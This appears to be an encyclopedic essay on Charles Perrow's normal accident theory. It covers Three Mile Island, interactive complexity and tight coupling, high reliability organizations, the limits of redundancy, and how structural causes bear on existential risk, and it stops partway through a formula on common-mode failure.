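# Normal accidents and organizational failure as causes of catastrophe

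## Ignorance, incentives and structure as causes of disaster

A normal accident, or system accident, is one in which several failures interact in a way that neither the designers nor the operators of a technology anticipated. "Normal" means inherent in the system, and such accidents can be very rare. Charles Perrow, who introduced the term, compared them to death: "It is normal for us to die, but we only do it once" (quoted in a *Book Review* on an Ohio University site).

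The idea of normal accidents belongs to the wider study of organizational failure, which looks at how companies, armed forces and public agencies lose control of the hazards they manage. Two common explanations for human-caused disasters are that nobody knew enough to prevent them and that somebody gained by running the risk. Perrow proposed a third, arguing that the way a system's parts and people connect can lead to disaster even when everyone involved tries hard to avoid it. It is debatable whether this structural cause is separate or just a form of ignorance or bad incentives, and the choice of remedy depends on the answer.

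Charles Perrow (1925–2019) was an American sociologist of organizations who joined Yale University in 1981. *Charles Bryce Perrow, 94* (New Haven Independent, 2019) describes *Normal Accidents* (1984) as his most acclaimed book. He came to the subject in 1979 through a position paper on the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. In *Getting to Catastrophe* (2012), he recalls concluding that complexity and tight internal connections can let small local failures bring down a whole system.

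Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford University, applied Perrow's idea to US nuclear weapons in a 1993 book. He had earlier worked in the Pentagon for the organization that serves the Joint Chiefs of Staff (CISAC biography, *Scott D. Sagan*). His conference abstract *Limits of safety* (1995) reports previously unknown near-accidents and attributes them to complexity, tight coupling and the parochial interests of members of the organizations involved.

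### Three candidate causes

Ignorance causes a disaster when the people who could have prevented it did not know that their conduct would lead to it. For example, a hypothetical chemical plant stores a solvent in a steel tank before any chemist has discovered that rust from the tank makes the solvent decompose violently in hot weather. The tank explodes in the first hot summer.

Misaligned incentives cause a disaster when people knowingly take a risk because they stand to gain while much of the harm would fall on others. Suppose a plant manager knows that a tank is rusting. Relining it would stop production for a month and cost him his bonus, while families living nearby would suffer most from an explosion, so he postpones the work and the tank explodes.

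Structure causes a disaster when the arrangement of parts, roles and information flows leads to it even though the people involved are informed and well-meaning. At the same plant, the owners have now relined the tank, everyone on site understands the solvent, and the manager lives beside the fence with his family. One night a cooling pump fails. The backup pump has no power because an electrician has just shut off its circuit for maintenance, and the tank overheats and explodes before the operators can trace the fault.

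The structural case is the contested one. A critic may attribute the explosion to ignorance, because someone who had compared the wiring diagram with the maintenance schedule could have predicted it. Another may point to incentives and ask who saved money by running both pumps from one circuit.

"Structure" also has a broader meaning. In *Thinking About Risks From AI*, Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) urge analysts to look beyond the person who misused a technology or the machine that malfunctioned and study the environment in which both operate, which includes incentives. Here, incentives and structure need to be separate categories, because a fine or a lawsuit changes what a manager stands to lose but not how the system's parts are connected.

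### The intervention test

An investigator can tell the causes apart by asking whether the disaster would have been prevented if the people involved had known more, if their rewards had been different, or if the system had been arranged differently, with the other two factors held fixed each time. In the third version of the plant, lectures on the solvent would not have helped, and neither would a larger penalty for explosions, since the manager already had his family at stake. A separate circuit for the backup pump would have prevented the disaster, as would a smaller tank farther from its neighbors or a design that heats up slowly enough for the operators to find the fault.

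The test is trivial without two limits, since perfect foresight or closing the plant would have prevented any accident there. The added knowledge must be something people could have obtained beforehand with reasonable effort and expense, and a change of arrangement should normally leave a system that still does its job. Much of the later dispute is about where to set these limits, especially the one on knowledge.

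Zwetsloot and Dafoe sort risks by a similar question. They write that analysts worried about misuse imagine a malicious person with different motives or less access, while analysts worried about accidents imagine a more competent or cautious engineer. From a structural perspective, changing any one person might leave the risk about the same. Their historical example is the European railroad system before the First World War. On one prominent interpretation, the railroads worked as intended, but their interlocking timetables forced governments into fast, all-or-nothing decisions about mobilization. This helped bring on a war that was largely the result of defensive choices and uncertainty. Historians still argue over how much the railroads mattered, so the case is better as an illustration of a structural cause than as proof that one was at work.

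Their other example shows how the test can overturn a first diagnosis. After one of Uber's self-driving cars killed a person in early 2018, commentators blamed its vision system, which would make the crash a technical failure. Investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough for emergency braking to prevent the collision, but engineers had deliberately turned emergency braking off. They feared an oversensitive system would make the car look bad beside its competitors, and they were under pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of cutting the project. A better vision system would therefore have made little difference, though different incentives might well have prevented the death.

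Perrow applied a strict standard of this kind to his own theory. In a normal accident, he writes, everyone tries very hard to play safe. He therefore did not count the 2011 Fukushima nuclear disaster as a normal accident, because the plant's operator, TEPCO, had by then admitted that it had chosen to ignore warnings about earthquakes and tsunamis, evaded regulations and trained its workers poorly. In his view, complexity and coupling aided the disaster but did not cause it. He said the same of the Bhopal gas leak, Chernobyl, the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill and BP's spill in the Gulf of Mexico.

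A year earlier, in *Fukushima and the inevitability of accidents*, Perrow (2011) had instead presented Fukushima as the kind of unpredictable, cascading disaster that normal accidents produce, though he also listed ignored warnings among the features of recent disasters. The later essay's verdict rests on what TEPCO admitted. The test therefore depends on who knew what, which may emerge late or never. Even evidence that managers ignored a warning doesn't show that incentives were to blame. They may have ignored it because heeding it was expensive or because they did not believe it, and disbelief is closer to ignorance.

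Often any one of several changes would have been enough to prevent a disaster. Understanding Society's *Sources of technology failure*, a blog essay on industrial disasters, divides their causes into system failures, organizational dysfunctions, behavioral shortcomings and regulatory failures, and notes that many disasters involve most or all of them. At BP's Texas City refinery in 2005, an instrument measured the flammable liquid in a tower only up to ten feet. The liquid rose past 80 feet, overflowed and exploded. The operators did not know the level because of the instrument, and replacing it would have been a change in structure as well as a remedy for ignorance. They also routinely ignored the alarm it gave above ten feet. In a case like this, the test identifies several sufficient changes, and the useful question is which is cheapest and most dependable.

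### Why the diagnosis matters

Forecasts, research and better instruments reduce ignorance. Liability law addresses bad incentives by making those who take risks pay for the resulting harm, and states try to do something similar through treaties. Neither approach helps much when the cause is purely structural, because the staff already understand the hazard and want to avoid it. The remaining options are to redesign the system or abandon it. Perrow favored splitting systems into modules so that a failure in one would not spread to the others. He thought society should abandon existing nuclear power plants because nobody could divide them this way.

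Misdiagnosing the cause of a disaster can do harm as well as waste money. Perrow (1999) argues in *Normal Accidents* that extra warnings and safeguards make a system more complex and so may help create new categories of accident. If he is right, adding them, which is the natural response to ignorance, can make a structural problem worse. The opposite mistake, calling a disaster structural when managers knowingly traded safety for profit, excuses those managers.

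*Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction* (Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg, 2020) classifies extinction risks by how a catastrophe starts, how it grows to a global scale, and how it reaches everyone. Planners can use these stages to decide when to intervene, and can also classify risks by cause to decide what kind of intervention to make.

### The time of perils

The causes of disaster matter especially to people concerned with the long-term future, who study existential risk, meaning the risk of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. Nature seems to contribute little of this risk. *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall, 2019) infers from the survival of *Homo sapiens* for at least 200,000 years that the yearly chance of extinction from natural causes is almost certainly below one in 14,000,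 or roughly 0.7 percent a century, and probably far lower. Toby Ord elsewhere puts the total risk of existential catastrophe by 2100 at one in six. His figure is a judgment and may be badly off, but if it is close to right, nearly all of the risk comes from human activity.

Many who hold such views also believe that humanity is living through a "time of perils", in which existential risk is high but will fall to a very low level if humanity survives this period. The phrase comes from the astronomer Carl Sagan (not Scott Sagan, who wrote the nuclear weapons study). The philosopher David Thorstad's *High risk, low reward* shows how much the expected value of humanity's future depends on this belief. If every century of human existence has value *v* and carries the same extinction risk *r*, humanity survives *i* more centuries with probability (1 − *r*)^*i*, and the expected value of all future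 centuries is *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*. This is 4*v* at a risk of 20 percent a century and 999*v* at 0.1 percent.

Suppose we cut this century's risk by a fraction *f* and leave later risks unchanged. The chance of survival rises by *fr*, and surviving the century is worth *v*/*r*, so the gain is *fv*. This can never exceed the value of a single century, however long the future might have been. The gain can be larger if risk falls after a time of perils. If the risk stays at 20 percent for two centuries and then drops to 0.1 percent, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth about 16*v*. If it drops only to 1 percent, the same cut is worth about 1.6*v*. If the dangerous period lasts fifty centuries, the gain falls to about 0.1*v*, because humanity would be unlikely to survive that long.

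The argument then depends on what would reduce the risk and by how much. Carl Sagan thought that human power had outgrown human wisdom, and Ord agrees. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has suggested that an optimist could expect insights to accumulate and standards of collective reasoning to rise over this century. Thorstad replies that these trends are moderate, familiar and much too weak to produce the manyfold drop in risk that the argument requires.

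Thorstad doubts that humanity will gain enough wisdom. A structural cause of disaster would raise a separate doubt, which no amount of wisdom about hazards could resolve. Suppose, for illustration, that better collective knowledge could eventually remove every source of existential risk except accidents that arise from how dangerous systems are arranged, and that these accidents contribute 1 percent a century. Risk would then settle at 1 percent a century instead of 0.1 percent, and on Thorstad's model the value of acting now would shrink about tenfold. If normal accidents are really failures of knowledge, better knowledge would eventually remove that 1 percent too.

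Growing wealth could also reduce the risk of catastrophe by changing people's incentives. In Leopold Aschenbrenner's economic model, people who grow richer gain less from further consumption and have more to lose, so a society that allocates its resources optimally shifts them toward safety until existential risk falls toward zero. Thorstad objects that actual societies may allocate resources badly, since safety is a global public good and each country would rather let others pay for it. He adds that safety technology can create risks of its own, since a machine that could deflect asteroids away from Earth could also deflect them toward it. Perrow's claim about safeguards would also challenge the model's assumption that more safety output always means less risk, which need not hold if each new safeguard complicates the system it protects.

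Recent proposals for getting through the dangerous period also concentrate on knowledge and incentives. Forethought's *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025) recommends speeding up several kinds of AI applications. Forecasting and fact-checking tools would help people anticipate problems, while automated negotiation and treaty verification would help where local incentives block an outcome everybody would prefer. Other tools would address particular dangers, for example by monitoring for pandemic pathogens. Forethought allows that other applications might help too, but none of its examples is a tool for finding and loosening dangerous connections inside hazardous systems.

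The argument has a gap in scale, because Perrow's best-known cases are industrial, and an accident at a reactor or refinery can ruin a region without threatening humanity. A structural cause matters to the time of perils only if it also operates in a system that could endanger everyone. Of the systems Perrow and Scott Sagan studied, nuclear arsenals come closest.

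## Interactive complexity and tight coupling

Perrow based his theory on an accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station. On 28 March 1979, a reactor there lost about a third of its cooling water while its operators worried that it had too much. The core overheated and was severely damaged, and some radioactive gas escaped. Nobody died of radiation injuries. A presidential commission, the reactor's manufacturer and Perrow each explained the accident differently.

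### Three Mile Island step by step

The plant had two loops of water. Water in the primary loop, kept liquid by high pressure, carried heat from the reactor core to a steam generator. There it heated the water in a separate secondary loop, which turned to steam and drove the turbine. A tank called the pressurizer, normally half full of water and half full of steam, controlled the pressure in the primary loop and cushioned it against shocks.

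Perrow's account begins in the secondary loop, where perhaps a cup of water leaked from a seal in the equipment that purified the loop's water. The leak probably caused a false signal, and two feedwater pumps stopped, so the steam generator could no longer remove heat from the primary loop. Emergency pumps started as designed, but they were pumping against valves that workers had closed during maintenance two days earlier and had not reopened. Two lights on the control panel could have revealed the mistake, but a repair tag covered one of them, and eight minutes passed before anyone noticed.

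Eight seconds after the first pump stopped, control rods dropped into the core and ended the nuclear chain reaction. The core kept producing heat because the products of fission continue to decay, and that decay cannot be stopped. A National Academies chapter, *Three Mile Island and Bhopal*, equates the remaining heat with that of a 55-megawatt reactor.

Pressure in the primary loop had risen by then, and a relief valve at the top of the pressurizer opened to reduce it. The valve should have closed once the pressure fell, but it stuck open, and about 32,000 gallons of coolant escaped through it over the next 140 minutes. A control room indicator, installed after an earlier failure of the same valve, showed it as closed. The indicator registered only the command sent to the valve, not its actual position. The operators could also check readings from the drain pipe behind the valve, but the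 valve had been leaking for weeks, which made those readings unreliable, as Perrow pointed out in *Normal Accident at Three Mile Island* (1981). All four failures, from the stopped pumps to the misleading indicator, came within the first thirteen seconds.

As the pressure fell, high-pressure pumps began to inject cold water into the reactor. This was the right response to a leak, but the operators did not know about it. No instrument measured the water level in the core, so they relied on the level in the pressurizer, which was rising. Steam was forming in the overheated loop and pushing water toward the open valve, so the pressurizer filled while the reactor emptied. Standard procedure was to keep the pressurizer from filling completely, or "going solid", because without its cushion of steam a shock could break the pipes. The operators therefore cut back the cooling water.

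Part of the core then boiled dry. The metal cladding of the fuel rods reacted with steam and produced hydrogen, which later exploded in the containment building and raised the pressure there to about half the design limit. An operator testified that he and his colleagues had dismissed this pressure spike as a possible instrument fault. Perrow thought that a reasonable guess, since other instruments were malfunctioning. So many alarms were sounding that the operators turned some off, and the computer's printed log fell up to an hour and a half behind events.

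The President's Commission on the accident blamed many parties but named inappropriate actions by the operators and their supervisors as the major cause. Consultants to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator, instead attributed the human errors to poor equipment design, poor presentation of information, and inadequate procedures and training. Perrow went further, writing that "the system caused the accident, not the operators" (quoted in *High reliability organizations*, 2019). He also thought inquiries were biased against operators. Staff often depart from procedure without harm, and nobody records those occasions. Investigators see only the departures that came before an accident, and they judge them with knowledge the operators lacked.

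### Complexity, coupling and two kinds of accident

Perrow traced the accident to two properties of the plant. One is interactive complexity, the degree to which parts of a system can affect each other in unplanned, unfamiliar or invisible ways. An assembly line can have many parts without being complex in this sense, because each station affects the next in a visible order. Perrow calls such interactions linear. Complexity increases when unrelated equipment sits close together, when one component serves several subsystems, or when operators must infer what is happening from indirect readings. Processes that nobody fully understands, such as some chemical reactions, also add to it.

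The steam generator at Three Mile Island served both loops, so a failure there disturbed both at once and gave the operators two sets of symptoms to tell apart. Some connections are much less obvious. In 1978, an operator at the Rancho Seco nuclear plant in California dropped a light bulb while changing it in a control panel. The bulb short-circuited some sensors and controls, and the reactor shut down automatically. Without the sensors, the operators could not tell what condition the reactor was in.

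The other property is tight coupling, the absence of slack between parts, so that a change in one reaches the others before anyone can intervene. A tightly coupled process allows no delay between steps, which must follow a fixed order. Usually there is only one way to reach the result, and there is little spare material, equipment or staff. In the Babcock & Wilcox design used at Three Mile Island, the steam generators could boil dry in two or three minutes, compared with fifteen and thirty minutes in two designs by other firms.

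Builders can add slack without making failures any less common. The DuPont family built gunpowder mills along the Brandywine River with thick masonry walls on three sides and a thin wooden front facing the water. When the powder in one mill exploded, the debris flew into the river and the neighboring mills survived.

Perrow worried about the combination of the two properties. He recognized that when several failures interact but people have enough time to work out the problem, no normal accident follows. A fast process is also manageable if its failures are familiar, because engineers can prepare an automatic response to each one.

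Perrow contrasted normal accidents with component failure accidents, in which one or more parts fail and the consequences follow an anticipated path. His example is the Fermi reactor near Detroit, where a loose piece of sheet metal blocked the flow of coolant and part of the core melted. The metal surprised investigators because it was a late safety addition that did not appear on the blueprints. But any engineer would have expected the blockage to cause overheating.

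Two months after the Three Mile Island accident, Babcock & Wilcox argued that a single valve had failed and that the operators should have coped with it. Perrow thought that owners prefer this kind of diagnosis because they can replace a part and keep the system. He counted many failures at the plant, most of them trivial on their own, and argued that the damage came from how they combined. In such systems, he wrote, small failures together can do far more harm than the sum of their separate effects.

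Perrow estimated that normal accidents are a small minority of accidents. US nuclear plants were filing roughly 3,000 reports of safety-related events a year. He judged that about 10 percent of these described accidents, meaning events that disrupted at least a whole subsystem, and that perhaps 5 to 10 percent of those accidents were normal. That comes to between 15 and 30 normal accidents a year, almost none of which did serious harm.

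### Perrow's chart

Perrow compared industries on a chart with linear and complex interactions along one axis and loose and tight coupling along the other. The post office is linear and loosely coupled, since letters pass through a familiar sequence of steps and can wait a day at any of them. A dam is linear but tightly coupled. If it breaks, nobody can hold back the water, but engineers can predict where it will go. A research and development firm is complex and loosely coupled, because its projects affect one another in surprising ways but can usually miss a deadline without disaster. Nuclear power plants are both complex and tightly coupled, so normal accidents should be most common there.

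An industry can change its position. Perrow thought that air traffic control began as a complex system and became more linear through redesign. Such redesigns often make a system less efficient, because complexity tends to come from the pursuit of efficiency. For instance, a plant that uses waste heat from one process to warm another saves fuel, but a fault in either process can disturb both.

### The authority dilemma

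The two properties also require conflicting styles of management. In a complex system, operators need the freedom to act on their own judgment, because manuals cannot cover unforeseen failures. In a tightly coupled system, one operator's action quickly affects everyone else's work and there is no time to confer. This favors central control, with staff following procedures that engineers have analyzed in advance.

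A dam can therefore have central management and a research firm can delegate, but a nuclear plant needs to do both at once. Perrow concluded that no organization can do both, and that all nuclear plants will be "badly run" in one way or another.

The operators at Three Mile Island followed an established rule against filling the pressurizer with water, but in this case the rule was wrong. After the accident, new instructions told operators to keep injecting water even at the risk of filling it. According to Perrow, these instructions proved dangerous at another plant several months later, and the experts moved back toward the old rule. A member of the President's Commission observed that operators have to decide whether to cut the injection before they can know that cutting it would be wrong.

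Still, the demands conflict only if the same people must meet both at the same moment. An organization might run routine work from the center and hand authority to the control room in an emergency. Perrow's argument does not settle whether staff can recognize when to make this switch and make it quickly enough, but researchers can observe whether they do.

### What "inevitable" means

Perrow's claim that such systems will inevitably have accidents has several parts, and some are much stronger than others:

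1. Equipment, procedures and people all fail sometimes, and in a large system some of these failures will coincide.
2. In an interactively complex system, some coinciding failures will interact in ways that the designers did not foresee and the operators cannot quickly understand.
3. If the system is also tightly coupled, some of these interactions will spread before the operators can stop them.
4. The system will keep these properties and stay in use for long enough that such a combination eventually occurs.
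5. The system will therefore have a normal accident sooner or later.

For the accident to be a catastrophe, the system must also contain something very dangerous, such as radioactive fuel or a toxic gas.

Few people would dispute the first premise. Staff at Three Mile Island testified that the plant had one or two thousand valves and that they expected to occasionally find one or two in the wrong position for no good reason.

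The case for the second premise rests largely on the number of possible combinations. A system with *n* parts has *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs of parts and *n*(*n* − 1)(*n* − 2)/6 groups of three. Fifty parts form 1,225 pairs and 19,600 triples, and a thousand valves form 499,500 pairs and more than 166 million triples. Nobody can test or rehearse them all. Perrow noted that the nuclear industry trained its operators only for accidents that the designers had anticipated, and those accidents generally had one major cause.

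Most of these combinations are harmless, however. Suppose that each of the 50 parts is out of order 1 percent of the time, independently of the others. Two or more parts are then out of order about 9 percent of the time, but any particular pair is out of order together only 0.01 percent of the time. The risk depends on how many of the 1,225 pairs are dangerous and on whether some parts tend to fail together, and the number of pairs doesn't measure either. Designers can also rule out many combinations at once, for example by putting a wall between two groups of machines. The safety engineer Nancy Leveson studies the same features of system accidents as Perrow but, as *High reliability organizations* observes, has more confidence that better engineering and organization can deal with them.

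There is also a logical objection to the word "inevitably". Complexity and coupling are lasting conditions, and *Perrow's 'System Accidents'*, a commentary on aviation safety, points out that conditions cannot produce an event such as an accident without a trigger. This is correct, but it barely weakens the argument, because the first premise guarantees that small failures will keep occurring. Perrow himself considered the particular trigger relatively insignificant.

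The fourth premise matters more because it turns a possibility into a near-certainty. If the yearly chance of an accident is a constant *p*, the chance of at least one accident in *n* years is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. At 1 percent a year, this comes to 63 percent over a century. At 0.01 percent a year, it is only about 1 percent over a century and reaches 63 percent after 10,000 years. Accidents at both rates are "inevitable" in Perrow's sense, since the chance of at least one accident approaches certainty over time at any constant rate above zero. Inevitable accidents can therefore be frequent or rare, and a technology that has them may still be safer than its alternatives.

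Even this weak kind of inevitability disappears if the risk falls quickly enough. If the yearly chance of an accident starts at 1 percent and halves every decade, the chance that it ever happens is only about 18 percent. Redesign can reduce a risk that comes from the way a system is arranged, as Perrow's example of air traffic control suggests, although Perrow could argue that practice alone does not.

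In 1981 Perrow counted at least sixteen serious accidents or near accidents at US nuclear plants before Three Mile Island and predicted about sixteen more in the next five years, during which the industry would accumulate some 400 years of plant operation. That is a rate of 4 percent per plant per year. The forecast is hard to assess because "near accident" can cover many kinds of events, but no US commercial reactor has since had an accident as severe as the one at Three Mile Island.

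A good safety record over a short period would not have refuted Perrow. He noted that the nuclear industry had about 500 reactor-years of experience in 1979, but fewer than 35 with reactors as large as the one at Three Mile Island. Even if such reactors had a serious accident an average of once every 100 reactor-years, there would be a 70 percent chance of seeing none in 35.

### Which technologies to keep

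Perrow based his policy advice on how much harm a technology could do and how costly it would be to replace. He would abandon technologies with great catastrophic potential and cheap alternatives, and he put nuclear power and nuclear weapons in this group. He would restrict some marine transport and DNA research, which are somewhat less dangerous or harder to replace. He would tolerate and improve chemical plants, air traffic control, mining and road traffic.

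This ranking gives extra weight to deaths that come all at once. Perrow objected that conventional risk assessment treats fifty deaths in scattered road accidents the same as fifty deaths in a town of a hundred people, even though the second case also destroys a community. He thought the public was reasonable to care about this and about who bears the risk, even where experts looked only at the expected number of deaths.

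The case for abandoning nuclear power depends heavily on what would replace it. In 1981 nuclear plants produced about 12 percent of US electricity, and Perrow argued that other power stations had more than twice that much idle capacity. However, his analysis covers accidents and leaves out the pollution from burning fossil fuels, which does harm gradually even when plants run normally. If fossil fuels replaced nuclear power, this pollution would weaken the case for abandonment.

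His treatment of chemical plants, which he regarded as complex and tightly coupled but still tolerable, is open to the opposite criticism. In December 1984, the year his book appeared, a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, released a cloud of toxic gas that killed about 2,000 people immediately and perhaps 8,000 more later. Perrow did not count Bhopal as a normal accident, but his measure of catastrophic potential also includes component failure accidents, so the disaster still suggests that he underestimated the harm such plants could do. The high cost of doing without chemicals might still justify tolerating the plants.

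### Was Three Mile Island a normal accident?

The Australian sociologist Andrew Hopkins argues in *The limits of normal accident theory* (1999) that the theory covers only a very small category of accidents, that its concepts are too poorly defined to show exactly which accidents it covers, and that it seems to be wrong in some crucial respects. He adds that later attempts to enlarge the theory by bringing in power and interest groups have replaced it with a different one.

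Perrow's own estimates support the objection about scope, but rarity is no defect in a theory of rare accidents. The lack of clear definitions is more serious. Engineers can measure how many minutes a steam generator takes to boil dry, but they have no common unit for comparing the coupling of a dam with that of a laboratory, or for measuring the complexity of either. Perrow placed industries on his chart by judgment. Without an independent measure, a supporter could call any system complex after an accident and any system linear after a long safe period, and no evidence could then count against the theory. Even Perrow did not always distinguish complexity from coupling. His 1981 article described the parts of accident-prone systems as "highly interactive, or 'tightly coupled'", as if these meant the same thing.

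Hopkins (2001), in *Was Three Mile Island a 'Normal Accident'?*, argues that the theory fails even in its model case. In his view, management failures, especially in communicating information, readily explain the accident. He also suggests that Perrow wanted to shift blame away from front-line operators, and that a management explanation does this equally well.

The strongest evidence for this view comes from the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio. On 24 September 1977, eighteen months before Three Mile Island, the same kind of relief valve stuck open there, and the operators cut back the injection of cooling water when they saw the pressurizer filling. According to the American Nuclear Society's *TMI operators did what they were trained to do*, events at the two plants were almost identical for the first 20 minutes. Then an operator at Davis-Besse realized what was wrong, and his crew stopped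 the leak before it could damage the core.

Babcock & Wilcox sent an engineer to investigate, and he urged the company to warn every plant with similar equipment against cutting the injection too early. According to Perrow, the engineer's superior took up the warning, but it moved slowly through the company and stalled for months in the customer service division. A colleague met the responsible manager at the water cooler and asked about it. The manager replied, roughly, that it was okay and there was no problem, then hurried off to a meeting. The colleague could not tell whether he meant that there was no danger of filling the pressurizer or no danger of uncovering the core. The company sent the warning to its customers only after the Three Mile Island accident.

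An engineer at the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power utility, had also described the sequence in advance. His report reached the NRC in November 1977 and Babcock & Wilcox the following April. Nine months later the company replied that it had already considered these matters.

Perrow knew all this in 1981 and did not think it showed a failure of management. Utilities were then sending the NRC about 2,000 event reports a year, and he asked how many warnings anyone could heed. The manager at Babcock & Wilcox told investigators that the memo had been a low priority next to more urgent safety work. Perrow accepted this and argued that only hindsight showed the priority to be wrong. Some of the company's experts also disagreed with the advice because they feared that continued injection would fill the pressurizer completely with water. The warning would have helped the operators only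 if they had recognized the leak, which they did not.

Perrow could also answer that good management does not prevent such accidents. Commonwealth Edison, which ran the Dresden 2 reactor near Chicago, had a reputation as one of the two best-managed utilities in the country. After a steam valve malfunctioned there, a stuck indicator led the operators to think that the reactor had too little water. They added more, and water got into the steam lines. When they briefly opened and closed a relief valve, the resulting shock forced open several safety valves, which then failed to close because of a design error. The pressure in the containment building reached almost half of its design limit. The operators at Three Mile Island wrongly believed that their reactor had too much water, not too little, but the two accidents developed in much the same way.

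Hopkins has the better argument on the narrow question of definition. A normal accident requires an unanticipated interaction, and by March 1979 engineers at the company that designed the reactor had anticipated the most important one. They had also singled it out from many other reports and pressed for a warning, so the number of reports does not explain why the company failed to send the warning. Perrow's point that the operators might not have known when to apply the warning is stronger, although a simple instruction to keep the injection running when in doubt might still have saved the core.

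But Davis-Besse also provides some support for Perrow. The reactor was running at only about 9 percent of capacity, so it had much less heat to remove, and the crew had more time to find the stuck valve before the core was damaged. At Three Mile Island the reactor was producing far more heat, and a similar period of confusion led to much more damage. His account of tight coupling would predict this contrast, though a single pair of accidents cannot prove it.

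### A test on refineries

The argument over Three Mile Island concerns a single accident. Comparing many plants would provide better evidence, and oil refineries are well suited to such a comparison. Perrow considered the petrochemical industry mature, mostly well run and under strong financial pressure to operate safely, but still prone to normal accidents because its processes are complex and tightly coupled.

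In *Operationalizing and testing normal accident theory in petrochemical plants and refineries* (2001), Frederick Wolf of Pacific Lutheran University notes that researchers had rarely tested the theory since 1984, and he tests it statistically in this industry. Wolf (2002), in *Normal accident theory validated*, reports results for 70 US refineries from 1993 to 1997. He measured each refinery's reliability by how often it accidentally released hazardous substances, and compared this with the resources available to the organization. He treated a lack of resources as a source of tight coupling because it leaves a refinery with less slack. The relationship was statistically significant (*p* = 0.01). If no real relationship existed, one at least as strong would appear by chance in about 1 percent of such samples.

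Despite the paper's title, this finding gives Perrow only modest support. Statistical significance does not show that the effect is large. A refinery short of money may also neglect maintenance and training, which would cause more ordinary leaks, so Hopkins's management explanation predicts the same pattern. A count of releases also includes component failure accidents, which Perrow expected to be far more common than normal accidents. A sharper test would compare refineries with similar budgets and check whether the more complex ones have more accidents in which failures interacted unexpectedly.

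Smaller releases may be the best available substitute for normal accidents, which may be too rare to study directly, but using a substitute makes the result harder to interpret.

Wolf also suggests that tight coupling may come from managers' budget decisions as well as from the technology itself, which complicates Perrow's theory. Where that is so, an owner could loosen the coupling in a plant by paying for more staff, spare equipment or storage, and some accidents that look inevitable would result from spending decisions.

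## High reliability organizations and the limits of backup safeguards

If budget decisions can affect coupling, the way people run a technology may matter as much as its design. Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin, researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, began pursuing this idea in the 1980s. They looked for organizations that did dangerous, complicated work for long periods with very few serious accidents, which they called high reliability organizations, and tried to find out how they did it. The organizational psychologist Karl Weick helped turn their findings into a theory, which became the main rival to Perrow's.

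### Organizations that seldom fail

The Berkeley group watched people at work on ordinary days, whereas Perrow had started with an accident and reasoned backward. Their cases included two aircraft carriers, the US air traffic control system, electricity grids and the Diablo Canyon nuclear plant in California. Roberts counted an organization as highly reliable if it could have failed catastrophically tens of thousands of times but did not.

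The researchers credited these records to four features, according to *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011), a paper by three critics of the theory. One is that leaders give priority to both safety and performance, and everyone agrees on these goals. Another is heavy redundancy, meaning duplicate parts, people or checks that work when the first one fails. On a carrier, for example, at least three people control the setting of the gear that stops a landing aircraft, and the officer in charge of flight operations oversees them.

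These organizations also combine local authority with a strong common culture. Carriers have a strict chain of command, yet the lowest-ranking sailor on deck can abort a landing. Anyone who notices a problem is responsible for it until they solve it or someone better placed takes over. This combination directly addresses Perrow's authority dilemma. In Weick's account, training and shared values lead people to respond to a crisis in much the same way, so the center can influence their decisions without making them.

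The fourth feature is constant learning. An organization that might not survive its first big mistake cannot rely on trial and error, so its members study accidents and near misses elsewhere, tell each other stories about them and rehearse in simulations. Many organizations find this learning very hard. Weick and two colleagues later described the same outlook as a set of habits, including a preoccupation with failure, a reluctance to accept simple explanations and a willingness to defer to whoever knows most about the problem.

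If the theory is right, it weakens the third premise of Perrow's argument, that some unexpected interactions will spread before operators can stop them. Staff who expect trouble and have permission to act may catch these interactions in time.

But the researchers chose most of these organizations for their good records. Leveson, Dulac and colleagues (2009), in *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, object that such a sample cannot show which practices produced those records. Researchers would also have to look for the same practices in organizations that had disasters. If those organizations also held drills, duplicated their checks and declared safety their priority, the practices would explain little.

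Roberts's criterion is also easier to meet than it sounds. Suppose that an organization carries out 10,000 dangerous operations a year and has a 10 percent chance of a catastrophe each year. It has an 81 percent chance of getting through two years without one. If it does, it can claim 20,000 occasions on which it could have failed and did not, though few people would call it safe. Dulac and colleagues add that any organization with a much worse record would soon have to close, so the criterion excludes almost none. They would rather compare accident rates for similar activities over the same period, and they note that the rate for carrier landings is fairly high.

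### The arithmetic of redundancy

Perrow and his rivals disagree most about redundancy. Perrow thought it added complexity and encouraged people to take risks, while the Berkeley group saw it as a main source of safety.

The mathematician John von Neumann gave the idea of redundancy its modern form in 1956, while working out how to build a reliable computer from thousands of unreliable vacuum tubes. He proposed feeding the same data to several identical machines and accepting the result that most of them produced, which could make the system more reliable than any of its parts.

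*When Failure is an Option* (Downer 2009) explains that redundancy also gave engineers a way to prove reliability by calculation. US aviation regulators require that a safety-critical element of an airliner fail no more than once in a billion hours of use. Nobody can test for this directly, since a billion hours is about 114,000 years. But if a device has a 0.0001 chance of failing over some period, and an independent backup has the same chance, the probability that both fail is 0.0001 squared, or one in 100 million.

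The calculation assumes that the failures are independent. In June 1982, a British Airways Boeing 747 flew into a cloud of volcanic ash over the Indian Ocean, which stopped all four engines. The aircraft could fly on one engine, and the industry had thought the loss of all four so improbable that it taught pilots to treat any sign of it as an instrument fault. After the plane glided down out of the ash, the crew restarted the engines and landed safely in Jakarta.

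The ash caused a common-mode failure, in which one event disables several supposedly independent safeguards at once. The event can also come from inside the system. In 1996 the guidance computer of the European rocket Ariane 5 produced a number too large for it to handle and shut down. It passed control to an identical backup, which made the same calculation and shut down milliseconds later, and the rocket broke apart. On a Lockheed L-1011 airliner, the shared cause was a maintenance error. Staff had refitted the oil lines of all three engines without the rings that prevent leaks.

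A simple formula shows how much such links matter. Suppose a system has *n* devices, each of which fails with probability *p*, and that a share *b* of these failures come from causes common to all the devices. The probability that every device fails is then roughly

*bp* + ((1 − *b*)*p*)^*n*

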